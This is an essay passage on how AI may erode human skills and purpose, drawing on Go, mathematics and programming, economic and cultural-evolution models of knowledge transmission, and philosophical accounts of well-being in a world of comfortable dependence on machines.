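Players might also have just memorised the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this by leaving out the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, although 99 percent of games have reached a new position by move 21. These results make it unlikely that players were just reciting whole openings. Players could still have memorised parts of the board, because a new position can contain a corner they have studied many times. The first test would also leave in memorised second-best moves, because they differ from KataGo's choice.

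Go players have converged most in how they play the corners. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the standard patterns professionals use to open play in a corner, drawing on nearly 70,000 games from 2003 to 2021. For years, the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of all those played. After strong programs became publicly available in 2017, the share of the top four rose to as much as 37 percent. The most popular new pattern had almost never appeared before.

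The best players converged most. In 2021, the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8 percent of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals, against 52.6 percent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because programs show which move is better without explaining why, so it takes a strong player to learn from them. The researchers also found that players now spend less time on standard openings and more on the later stages, where they can't rely on preparation and still have to think for themselves.

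Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, was 15 when AlphaGo beat Lee. Before a match he spends most of his waking hours studying KataGo, and he told Michelle Kim that AI "gives me a reason to keep improving". He and Lee drew opposite conclusions from the fact that no human can be the best at Go. Age may partly explain the difference, since Lee had spent his whole career developing a style that AI devalued. But Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, also had to abandon much of what she had learned, and she kept playing. She said AI made her more confident by showing her how often the leading men make mistakes. Women had long struggled to get into the male circles where the best players trained, and AI programs gave them an equally strong training partner at home.

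In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo beat the Go program KataGo by two games to one with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz that professionals lose around 90 percent of their casual games against the program FineArt with the same head start, but that the organisers of Shin's match had turned off some of KataGo's features for playing handicap games. In the second game, Shin got through a very complicated corner fight because he had memorised the answers from KataGo beforehand. The handicap made an otherwise hopeless match worth watching, and the sponsors plan to repeat it every year, possibly against a stronger KataGo.

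Contests between people work only if the players keep to the rules. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a first-hand account of a Go school, describes students who set out to play a normal game, got stuck on an annoying move and glanced at the AI program running on their second monitor. Most cheated out of curiosity or laziness, and some because they didn't want to look incompetent. These students had chosen to learn Go, and no employer was pressing them to work faster, but they still let the program do the thinking they had come to learn.

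### Mathematicians after the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). No human has read the whole proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

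In March, *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) urged mathematicians to keep up with the technology and think about how to respond. In September, *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) called the effect on research "seismic and irreversible" and said that some of Baker's colleagues had been in denial about it. Writing later, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them at perhaps the hardest kind of thinking there is.

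Many mathematicians chose the work because they enjoy it. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes the pleasure of exploring the unknown with only a blank sheet of paper and one's mind, and argues that nobody would stay in the profession without finding that satisfying. A June 2026 essay in the Boston Review says that the prize-winning mathematician Pierre Deligne chose research after learning that "one could earn one's living by playing". Mathematicians can still do mathematics for pleasure when Claude is better at it. But universities and governments pay them partly for their results, and it is less clear who would pay them to rediscover by hand what a machine could produce overnight.

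Other mathematicians argue that the profession was rewarding the wrong thing anyway. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis complains that the profession gives the best jobs to whoever proves the hardest theorems and treats intuition and explanation as secondary. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in summer 2026 that the field should put less weight on being first to a proof and more on digesting proofs, including explaining and refereeing them. McBurnett also quotes Tao saying that "some things are being lost".

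De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, so results like this one don't threaten mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, and their definition doesn't change that. It does identify work that remains for people, because understanding, like physical fitness, is something each person has to gain for themselves. But this work is a less secure source of jobs. If AI becomes better at explaining proofs as well as finding them, people will still have to understand them, but they may not need other mathematicians to help.

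The change may be harder for people who have not yet become mathematicians. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu writes that many friends in their early twenties feel "disheartened and torn" about pursuing a subject they took up for fun. Students have to decide whether to spend years training for a job that may look very different by the time they finish, whereas an established professor can redirect a career towards explanation. Not all established researchers are at ease either; Pagel (2026) calls her essay *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* "an existential crisis of ...".

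All this testimony comes from people who chose to write or speak in public, some within days of the Riemann proof. It shows what mathematicians worry about but not how many share each view, and it is too early to know whether they will work less or lose skill.

### Programmers

AI's effect on work is further along in programming. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. In the results, published that December as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, they said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work. About 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work was tasks they would not otherwise have done, and many felt able to take on work outside their speciality.

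Some of them also feared losing the technical depth they needed to check Claude's code, and a few solved some problems without Claude to keep up their skills. Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which engineers learned less when they had AI, gives that fear some support.

Engineers disagreed about whether they missed writing code. One with 25 years' experience said feeling competent at it was a core part of their job satisfaction. Another had always believed they enjoyed writing code, then realised they only enjoyed what they got out of it. The tool therefore took away work the first engineer valued, while giving the second more of what they enjoyed. That difference may help explain why the heaviest delegators in Anthropic's June 2026 survey were so optimistic about their sense of meaning.

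These engineers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and were answering their employer's questions, so they may be more enthusiastic than most programmers. They were also describing an early stage: in 2025, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. A year later, Anthropic's agents were working far more hours than its employees. An engineer who enjoyed directing one assistant in 2025 may feel differently about approving the work of a dozen.

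### Which of these fields most work resembles

Chess and Go survived because people want to see what a human can do. The rules exclude machines, and a game full of human mistakes can be more entertaining than a perfect one. Sport and live music are similar, as is some care work, where people want a particular person to do it. But in most paid work, as in programming, people mainly want the result. Someone with a burst pipe or cancer would not accept a worse result to give a plumber or a researcher the satisfaction of working unaided. Mathematics is somewhere in between, because people value both the theorem and the understanding, but those who only want to use the theorem don't need to understand it.

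A society could make rules to protect more human work, as chess does. That would probably be easiest for activities people already do for their own sake. Even then, few people could make a living from it. The records that Choi and colleagues used contain only 1,714 professional Go players over 19 years. The millions of keen amateur chess players are encouraging for Bostrom's idea of artificial purpose, but most of them play in the evenings and are needed elsewhere during the day.

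The evidence from all four fields also comes mostly from people who stayed. Shin and colleagues could measure only the moves of professionals who were still playing, and Anthropic could interview only engineers who still worked there. Lee's reasons for leaving are on record because he was famous. A less famous professional who lost interest and quit in 2018 would appear in the Go databases only as a name with no more games. Researchers could use those databases to follow everyone who was active in 2015, find out who stopped and ask them why. Children who might have taken up Go but didn't would be much harder to find.

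People who left could also move to another field. Lee now designs board games, gives talks and teaches, and he told Michelle Kim that he was looking for "a new domain that I can enjoy and excel at". In 2019 there were still many fields where a talented person could hope to outperform any machine. If AI takes the lead in most of them, people in Lee's position will have fewer fields to move to.

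## How losses pass to the next generation and whether they can be reversed

Lee Sedol could give up Go and still play it better than almost anyone alive, but a child who never takes up the game has no skill to return to. Similarly, a tax adviser who has AI write her letters can start writing them again and will probably be back in practice within weeks. Her trainee, who has never written one, would have to learn from the beginning and would need someone to learn from.

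Suppose a profession has equal numbers of people at every age from 25 to 65 and stops taking on juniors. After ten years it has lost a quarter of its members, after twenty years half, and after forty years all of them. For much of that time nothing seems wrong, because experienced people are still there to handle the difficult cases.

### What each generation takes as normal

The adviser can tell that her letters have got worse because she remembers writing better ones, but her trainee has no such memory and may assume that AI has always written them. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar pattern, which he called *shifting baselines*. He argued that each generation in his field took the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so nobody saw the full extent of a long decline. If skills fade in the same way, complaints will come mostly from older people,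 and younger people may dismiss the complaints as nostalgia.

The next generation will sometimes be right not to miss a lost skill. Few adults wish they could shoe a horse. Norms can also shift back, as when people take up bread-making or film photography that their parents were glad to give up. But people revive such skills as hobbies, a few at a time, and can still buy bread from a shop. Good evidence on attitudes to AI will take a while, because people who learned their work with it from the start are only now beginning their careers.

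### Learning beside weaker experts

Juniors pick up tacit knowledge by doing routine work beside someone who knows the job, and routine work is often what AI takes over first. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models the economic effects and finds that growth can slow even if every junior still has a job.

In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert combines her own skill with a set of routine tasks, which machines or novices carry out. A novice who works beside an expert ends up with exactly that expert's skill. The best experts each train several novices, so their methods spread, while the least skilled can't afford novices and produce nothing. If each working expert trains $n$ novices, output in the long run grows every generation by a factor of

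$$1+g=n^{\theta}$$

The exponent $\theta$ (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

Suppose the best tax adviser in a city used to train four juniors, and AI lets her manage with two. The other two find work with a mediocre adviser who couldn't afford juniors before. Nobody is unemployed, and output rises immediately because AI does the routine work better and the mediocre adviser is now in business too. But two of the next generation's experts have learned mediocre methods, which they will teach to their own juniors.

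In the example Ide plots, $\theta$ is 0.5 and automation cuts $n$ from 1.7 to 1.2, so growth per generation falls from about 30 percent to about 10. Under Ide's formula, output is at first 68 percent higher than without the new machines. This gain shrinks to 41 percent after one generation and 19 percent after two. It is gone after three, and after four, output is 16 percent lower. These values are illustrative, so the exact timing means little. But the gains come first in any version of the example, so a government that judged automation by its early results would probably approve of it.

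Ide argues that juniors can't prevent this by paying the best experts to take them on, because they have no money and can't borrow it. A bank can neither check what tacit knowledge someone has acquired nor repossess it. Juniors can offer only cheap labour, which automation has made less valuable, and an expert may prefer the machine even to a junior who works for nothing. Ide shows that the future losses can outweigh the immediate gains if people value the future enough.

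AI can also increase how much juniors learn from experts. If it saves an expert enough supervision time to run three projects instead of one, she may train more juniors than before. Automating work that teaches nothing, such as formatting slides, does no harm in the model. An expert with fewer juniors may also teach each of them better. Ide thinks displacement has outweighed these benefits so far, but describes the evidence as preliminary.

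There is better evidence that it matters whom a junior works with. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues (2026), who used office closures and return-to-office orders at a large US firm to compare software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who didn't. The younger engineers with experienced colleagues nearby received more feedback and later wrote better code. In a study by Oyer (2006), economists who finished training in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions, which had a lasting effect on their research output. Neither study is about automation, but both support the link between early placement and later skill.

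For the fadeout scenario, Ide's main result is rather mild, because human expertise keeps growing, though more slowly, and machines in the model never take over the expert's own judgement. The outcome is much worse if each expert trains fewer than one novice on average, a case that Ide mostly sets aside. If every ten experts train only five successors and nobody can learn any other way, the number of experts halves every generation and falls to one-sixteenth after four.

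### Whether firms are hiring fewer juniors

Ide also collects the early studies of junior employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment held steady. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no matching decline among senior workers. Other researchers found fewer entry-level vacancies in exposed white-collar occupations, and a similar pattern in the United Kingdom.

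The 16 percent decline in young workers' employment is relative. It could have occurred if employment grew in less exposed occupations and stood still in exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that 16 percent of young workers lost their jobs.

The timing of AI's arrival also makes its effect hard to measure. Interest rates rose quickly in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were already cutting back when ChatGPT came out. Firms that want to save money usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and most new hires are young, so an ordinary slowdown could reduce junior employment without affecting senior employment. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from others too, for example because they were already reorganising. According to Ide, both of the main estimates hold up after adjustments for several economy-wide and industry trends, which makes a general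 slowdown less likely to be the whole explanation.

Other studies have found different results. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found gains in employment and wages for younger workers after AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that study's data may be too coarse to show the losses. In Brazil, de Souza (2025) found that AI seemed to displace young workers in administrative jobs and help them in production jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that chatbots were widely used in Denmark and had changed how people worked, but had little measurable effect on earnings.

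AI has probably reduced the number of junior jobs in the most exposed occupations, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Testing Ide's argument would require following the affected juniors to their next jobs, which the studies don't do. Press reports describe some graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. That fits the model, but it could happen in any weak job market.

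### When good advice reduces shared knowledge

Learning also produces knowledge for people the learner never meets. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own software, but if she posts the solution online, others can use it. If an AI agent fixes the bug for her, she has nothing to post. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this side effect of learning in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

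To make a good decision, people in the model need general knowledge, such as how infections work, and knowledge of their own case, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. The same effort produces both, but people make it only for the sake of their own case, because each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect them. When AI gives them advice about their case, they make less effort and so add less to the general knowledge everyone shares.

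Shared knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases appear and treatments change. If $X_t$ is the precision of shared knowledge in period $t$, then

$$X_{t+1}=\left[\Sigma^2+\frac{1}{X_t+\lambda I e_t}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $e_t$ is each person's effort, $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, $\lambda$ (lambda) is how much shared knowledge a unit of effort yields, and $\Sigma^2$ (sigma squared) measures how fast the world changes.

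Suppose $\Sigma^2$ is 0.1 and shared general knowledge, $X$, is 5. If people's combined contribution, $\lambda I e_t$, is also 5, $X$ stays at 5. If AI advice reduces the contribution to 2, $X$ falls to about 4.1 in the next period and eventually to 3.6. In the full model it would fall further, because general knowledge makes studying one's own case worthwhile. Someone who knows little about infections gains less from examining a patient closely, and so makes even less effort.

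Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a one percent fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by less than four percent, shared knowledge settles at a lower level but doesn't disappear as long as AI advice is imperfect. If effort falls by more than that, a community in the model keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. In this second case, once AI advice passes a certain accuracy, every community ends with no general knowledge, regardless of how much it had at the start.

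Four is a demanding threshold, since halving the reward for learning would then cut effort to a sixteenth. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the true figure because their paper is purely theoretical. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), mentions professions with mandatory training as cases where learning is "sticky" and AI would erode knowledge without eliminating it. Effort probably responds more strongly to the reward where nobody has to pass an exam, as among volunteers who answer questions online.

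The available evidence comes mostly from such volunteers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow after ChatGPT came out, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on topics that ChatGPT covers well. Fewer contributions to those sites don't mean that programmers as a group know less than they did.

Shared knowledge can withstand more precise advice when more people pool what they learn, but the benefit grows slowly. In large communities, the level of precision it can withstand rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of people, so a community of a thousand would need something like a million members to withstand advice twice as precise.

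The model's most questionable assumption is that personal advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge. A patient who takes the right antibiotic recovers whether or not she knows what bacteria are. Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind a doctor who notices the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease. An AI system that combined the patient's symptoms with general medical knowledge would remove that problem. People might then stop learning medicine altogether and stay healthy, which is much closer to the fadeout scenario than to the ruin in the model.

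Acemoglu and colleagues partly allow for this in an extension where AI produces general knowledge itself. Any steady supply of such knowledge, however small, keeps general knowledge from disappearing entirely. It also leads people to study more, because they have more to build on, although more accurate personal advice still reduces their effort. But the extension assumes that everyone can use new knowledge at once, which isn't always true. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 added a theorem to mathematics, but nobody has yet learned from it why the theorem holds.

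In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that the model also has no older experts, only a new group of identical people in each period. Robbins compares such experts to grandmothers, who in every human population anthropologists have studied help keep younger relatives alive and pass on what they know. An experienced doctor who teaches because she cares about her students and her reputation won't stop teaching when AI gives good advice. Adding even a few such people to the model would have the same effect as adding AI-generated knowledge, and complete collapse would no longer be possible.

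The objection is mathematically sound, but Robbins assumes there will always be grandmothers with knowledge to pass on. Old people are experts only if they learned something when they were young. Today's senior doctors trained before AI and could preserve medical knowledge for another twenty or thirty years, but it will eventually be lost if their juniors don't learn enough to replace them. Older experts could therefore delay the loss, perhaps long enough to matter, but they can prevent it permanently only if each generation trains the next.

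### How many learners a skill needs

A skill can also decline because too few people are learning it, even if all of them try hard. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, starts with a group of $N$ learners who all copy the most skilled person they can find. Most end up worse than the person they copied. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. Average skill changes each generation by

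$$\Delta \bar{z}=-a+b\,(0.577+\ln N)$$

where $a$ is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and $b$ is how much copies vary. Large groups do better because they are more likely to include someone who surpasses the original. The ratio $a/b$ measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The table shows how many learners it takes to keep a skill steady, and what happens to the skill in a large and a small group.

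| Difficulty of the skill ($a/b$) | Learners needed | Change with 10,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 80 | $+4.8b$ | $+2.5b$ |
| 8 | about 1,670 | $+1.8b$ | $-0.5b$ |
| 10 | about 12,400 | $-0.2b$ | $-2.5b$ |

A skill of difficulty 8 improves among 10,000 learners but decays among 1,000 equally able ones. A large population does not by itself prevent a skill from decaying, because $N$ includes only the people who learn the skill and can learn from one another. Billions of people will go on cooking, for example, but only a few hundred may ever learn to maintain a particular type of reactor.

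Henrich developed the model to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while people on the mainland had most of the same tools and hundreds more. Bone tools became rarer in the archaeological record and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Henrich estimates that only 800 to 1,000 people would have been learning any given skill, too few to preserve the difficult skills.

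Fish bones also disappear from Tasmania's archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and European visitors later described Tasmanians refusing fish with disgust. If their ancestors had fished, this would be a case of people coming to reject something their society had lost. But some archaeologists think the bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the ancestors may never have fished.

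Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute most of this account. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easier to make than the baskets and seaworthy bark canoes they kept making. They also reject the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person, because children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people copy only a parent, or whatever most others do, group size makes no difference. Henrich had considered learning from parents, but found that it only slows the change as long as people sometimes copy the most skilled.

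Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, such as a risky environment, and only two supported Henrich's prediction. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions Read's related objection that some small populations have highly complex technologies. In an experiment described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. The planes flew further over successive generations only when people saw a single design, perhaps because more than one was too much to remember.

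The dispute remains open. Vaesen had been less critical of the model in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), which concluded that it largely withstood his tests. Henrich and others answered the 2016 criticism, and Vaesen and colleagues responded with *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), which dismisses the Tasmanian effect as a red herring.

Tasmania is therefore poor evidence that a shrinking group loses its skills. The equation may suit modern professions better than the society it was meant to explain, since a surgeon can watch recordings of the best surgeons, whereas a hunter's son mostly watched his father. But recordings also make copying more accurate. If they reduce a skill's difficulty from 8 to 5, the number of learners needed to sustain it falls from about 1,670 to about 80.

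### Relearning and written records

People who have forgotten something usually relearn it faster than they first learned it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in the nineteenth century by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and relearning them later. Even after a month, relearning took him about a fifth less time than learning had. Memorising syllables is very different from practising a profession, and someone who had practised one for twenty years would probably save much more time relearning it.

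But the next generation doesn't inherit this advantage. If a generation of doctors loses its skill, many of them may be able to regain it with a few months of practice. Their successors would need the full training, which for a surgeon takes more than a decade. A society can therefore recover with far less training while the people who once had the skill are still working, even if hysteresis keeps some of them dependent for longer than expected.

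Once the people who had a skill are gone, anyone trying to recover it has to rely on what they left behind, and written instructions are rarely complete. A well-known example is Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the US W76 nuclear warhead. A plant in Tennessee made it until the late 1980s. When the government needed more to refurbish the warheads, it found that it had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the resulting problems had delayed the programme by at least a year and added about $70 million to its cost.

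Engineers at Los Alamos later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that a modern cleaning step removed it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered and couldn't have written it down, so better records would not have solved the whole problem. Ide quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that an apprentice picks up even rules that are "not explicitly known to the master himself".

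The engineers eventually made Fogbank again. They had a well-funded customer, samples to compare their results with, and plenty of experience with similar materials. Archaeologists have also taught themselves, by trial and error, to make some types of stone tool that had been out of use for thousands of years. So a skill can be recovered after all its teachers are gone, as long as some of its products survive and someone is willing to spend years on failed attempts.

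### Learning from the machine that replaced the teacher

In the fadeout scenario, people would also have a machine that still does the work, which neither the engineers nor the archaeologists had. A system that can draft a tax letter can draft many more for a trainee to study, and it can correct her attempts. Ide raises the possibility that AI could capture tacit knowledge and guide novices whenever they need help.

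Henrich's argument about group size would be weaker if every generation copied the same AI system. His groups lose skill because each generation copies the previous one's imperfect copies. With the same system to copy each time, those errors would not accumulate. People would remain less skilled than the system, but their grandchildren would be no less skilled than they were, even if only fifty of them were learning.

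Existing AI tutors give some support to this hope, especially those that teachers have helped to design. But they have mostly taught school and university subjects, which textbooks already cover well. Teaching tacit knowledge is harder, because a system that does something well may not be able to explain how. A beginner might therefore learn much less from an expert machine than an experienced professional would, as with Go programs. A trainee plumber also needs to feel how far a joint will turn before it cracks, and a chatbot can't let him practise that.

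Relearning a skill from an AI also requires that the AI is still available and will teach the skill. If people want a skill back because the AI has failed, or because they no longer trust the company that runs it, they can't rely on that AI to teach them. They would need to have prepared another way to learn.

### What would make a loss permanent

A skill is permanently lost, in the strict sense, only if nobody alive has it, no record or machine can teach it, and nobody can rediscover it by experiment. That may happen to a few obscure techniques, but it's unlikely for anything as widely practised and recorded as medicine or programming. Park and colleagues estimate that recovery would take centuries, but their estimate is poorly supported and gives no reason to think otherwise.

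A more realistic danger is that recovery stays possible but nobody attempts it. Training a new surgeon would still take more than a decade, and patients would gain nothing from it while the machines worked. Each generation would have the same reason to leave the job to the next, in which fewer people would remember why it mattered. If people had also handed over control of money and institutions, they might want to reopen the medical schools but have no means of doing it.

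Surgery shows how hard it could be to restore a lost skill, even with public support. Surgeons learn by operating on patients, who accept beginners today because there is no other way to train experienced surgeons. If a machine operated more safely than any human, a hospital would have to ask patients to accept a greater risk so that a student could learn a skill that nobody currently needed. Most would refuse, and a court might side with them. Simulators could replace some of that practice, as they do for pilots, but engineers would have to build them while there were still experienced surgeons to judge whether they felt realistic.

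## Whether comfortable dependence would be a catastrophe

Suppose the medical schools never reopen and nobody minds. Mira, born a century from now, is healthy and well housed, sings in a choir and has close friends. AI systems treat her illnesses, run the power grid and draft the laws that her parliament passes without really understanding them. Neither she nor anyone she knows could do these jobs, and it has never occurred to her to want to, so if something has gone wrong in her world, she won't complain about it.

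Her life could be good for her, but the future she lives in could still be a terrible loss if humanity might have had a much better one. Much of the disagreement about the fadeout scenario comes from treating these two judgements as one.

### How well Mira's life is going

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard accounts of what makes a life good for the person living it. Under *hedonism*, only the balance of pleasure over pain matters. Under *desire theories*, what matters is getting what one wants. *Objective list theories* include goods such as knowledge and friendship, which may benefit even people who neither want nor enjoy them.

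A hedonist would say Mira is doing very well, probably better than most people alive today. Jeremy Bentham, who measured pleasure by how long and how intense it is, would have found little to object to. But his measure implies that an oyster's life, with only faint pleasure, would be better than eighty years of rich human life if it lasted long enough, and many people reject that. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are better in kind, and that people who have known both kinds can tell which. His test is hard to apply to Mira because she has never spent ten years learning something difficult that other people needed her to know, and nobody today has lived as she does. Only the generation that handed the work over would know both lives, and they would be comparing life in their youth with life in their old age.

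Mira also gets nearly everything she wants, but desire theorists are careful about concluding from this that her life goes well. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but makes people crave it every morning. If well-being were simply the sum of satisfied desires, becoming addicted would make someone's life better. Many theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. This explains why the addiction isn't an improvement, but it doesn't settle the case of a monk who entered the monastery as a small child. He turns down work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what those lives are like. Mira likewise doesn't know what it is like to run a hospital. Some desire theorists would ask what she would want if she did, and nobody can answer with confidence.

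Even if a better-informed Mira would want responsibility, giving it to her now wouldn't help her. On a desire theory, people benefit only from getting things they actually want. The theory therefore supports telling her about other ways to live, but not forcing her to adopt one.

Mira's life looks worst on an objective list theory. She has friendship and pleasure, but little achievement, practical knowledge or self-direction. *Perfectionists*, who think that a good life develops human nature, would be especially critical. But the lists rarely include weights for each good, so it isn't obvious that Mira is worse off than an exhausted surgeon who achieves a great deal and hardly sees her children.

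Critics call such lists elitist because they imply that contented people are missing out. One response is a hybrid theory, in which achievement benefits people only if they want or enjoy it. Pushing Mira into an achievement she neither wanted nor enjoyed would then not benefit her. But she would still have been better off if she had grown up wanting to achieve something and had managed it.

### Nozick's experience machine

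The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or being loved, for the rest of their lives. They would not remember plugging in, so they would believe the experiences were real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to actually do things and to be a certain kind of person, and because the machine would confine them to a man-made reality.

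Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. When Dan Weijers gave students Nozick's original version of the scenario, 84 percent refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested a shorter version in *Nozick's experience machine*, and 71 percent refused.

The answers change when people imagine that they are already on the machine. In a 2010 study by Felipe De Brigard, students who were told nothing about their real lives split about evenly on whether to return to reality, well below 84 percent. Only 13 percent chose to return when their real life was in a prison, but that figure overstates the change because the prison gave them another reason to stay. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that people may be showing aversion to risk and *status quo bias*, a preference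 for whatever they already have.

Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking people what a stranger who had already spent half her life on the machine should do. Fifty-five percent chose the machine. He also found that about a third of the people who refused the original offer had ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

These results weaken the case against hedonism and also make it harder to trust anyone's reaction to Mira's life. People today may dislike her life, and Mira may like it, mainly because people prefer the life they already have.

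The machine is also a poor match for the fadeout scenario, because Mira's friends and choir are real. Someone who would refuse the machine because it deceives people would not have that reason to refuse her life. Hindriks and Douven's other scenario, a pill that improves how people feel without changing what they perceive, is closer to hers. 53 percent of people accepted the pill, compared with 29 percent for the machine.

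Newer versions of the thought experiment compare two lives that feel the same, only one of which is real. To isolate what Mira lacks, we could similarly compare two women who each spend their lives maintaining a valley's flood defences. One keeps the valley dry. The other believes she does, but machines redo her work every night. Many people would say the first has the better life, though both feel equally proud. If so, making a difference matters to people apart from how it feels. But the second woman is deceived and Mira isn't, so the comparison is stronger evidence against faking people's usefulness than against a life like Mira's, which nobody pretends is useful.

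### Wanting less because less is on offer

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls this an *adaptive preference*, one that people form because of what they can or can't have. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, since he no longer wants them. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

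The philosopher Martha Nussbaum found a more serious case in a desert area of southern India, where women were malnourished and had no reliable clean water but showed no anger until a government programme made them aware of what they lacked. Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen therefore ask what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they feel. Nussbaum's list of essential capabilities includes planning one's own life and taking part in political choices. Mira can plan her weeks and vote, but her vote changes very little.

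Mira's case is harder to judge than the Indian women's. A doctor could have confirmed that the women were malnourished, whatever they said. No such test exists for Mira, and only someone who already believes that control is worth having would see her loss.

Adapting to circumstances is also often sensible. A man of fifty who gives up hoping to play football for Brazil has not harmed himself. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to separate such cases from the fox's. In his view, the fox's preference is faulty because it has an explanation that the fox necessarily can't see. The fox could not go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew that he thought so only because they were out of reach. Colburn doesn't think an unconscious change of preference is enough to make it faulty, because people also get hungry and sleepy without deciding to. The man who gave up on football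 knows why he did and is content with the decision.

Colburn's distinction can help us judge Mira's contentment. If she says, "The machines do it better, and I would rather sing," she may be like the footballer. If she says that running a hospital is tedious and nobody sensible ever enjoyed it, she sounds more like the fox. It would help to tell her how people came to give up such work, then ask her again. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) also relies on the person's own appraisal, and argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few critics would disregard such preferences altogether.

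The fable also fits some of Mira's losses better than others. Nobody has stopped her from learning medicine. She doesn't bother because a machine already practices it well, so unlike the fox, she is passing up something she could have. But being needed as a doctor, or having a real say in how the country runs, may be out of her reach, so her indifference to those things deserves suspicion.

### When a loss counts as existential

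Even if Mira's life is worse than it might have been, that doesn't make her world an existential catastrophe. The term covers more than extinction, though. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that extinction alone makes a poor definition, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes anything that threatens the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development of intelligent life from Earth.

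One of Bostrom's categories is *flawed realization*, in which a civilisation develops mature technology but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and nobody can feasibly correct the failure. One of his examples is a future that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient. Mira's world would qualify if self-direction were such an ingredient and losing it removed most of the possible value. Bostrom acknowledges that deciding this requires a value judgement.

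*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses the term *unrecoverable dystopia* for a civilisation that survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Mira's world doesn't look terrible, but Ord allows for dystopias that their inhabitants want, as a topic page on the EA Forum explains. The page's main example is a busy, advanced society in which nobody is conscious. That society is easier to call a catastrophe than Mira's, because it contains nobody whose life could be going well.

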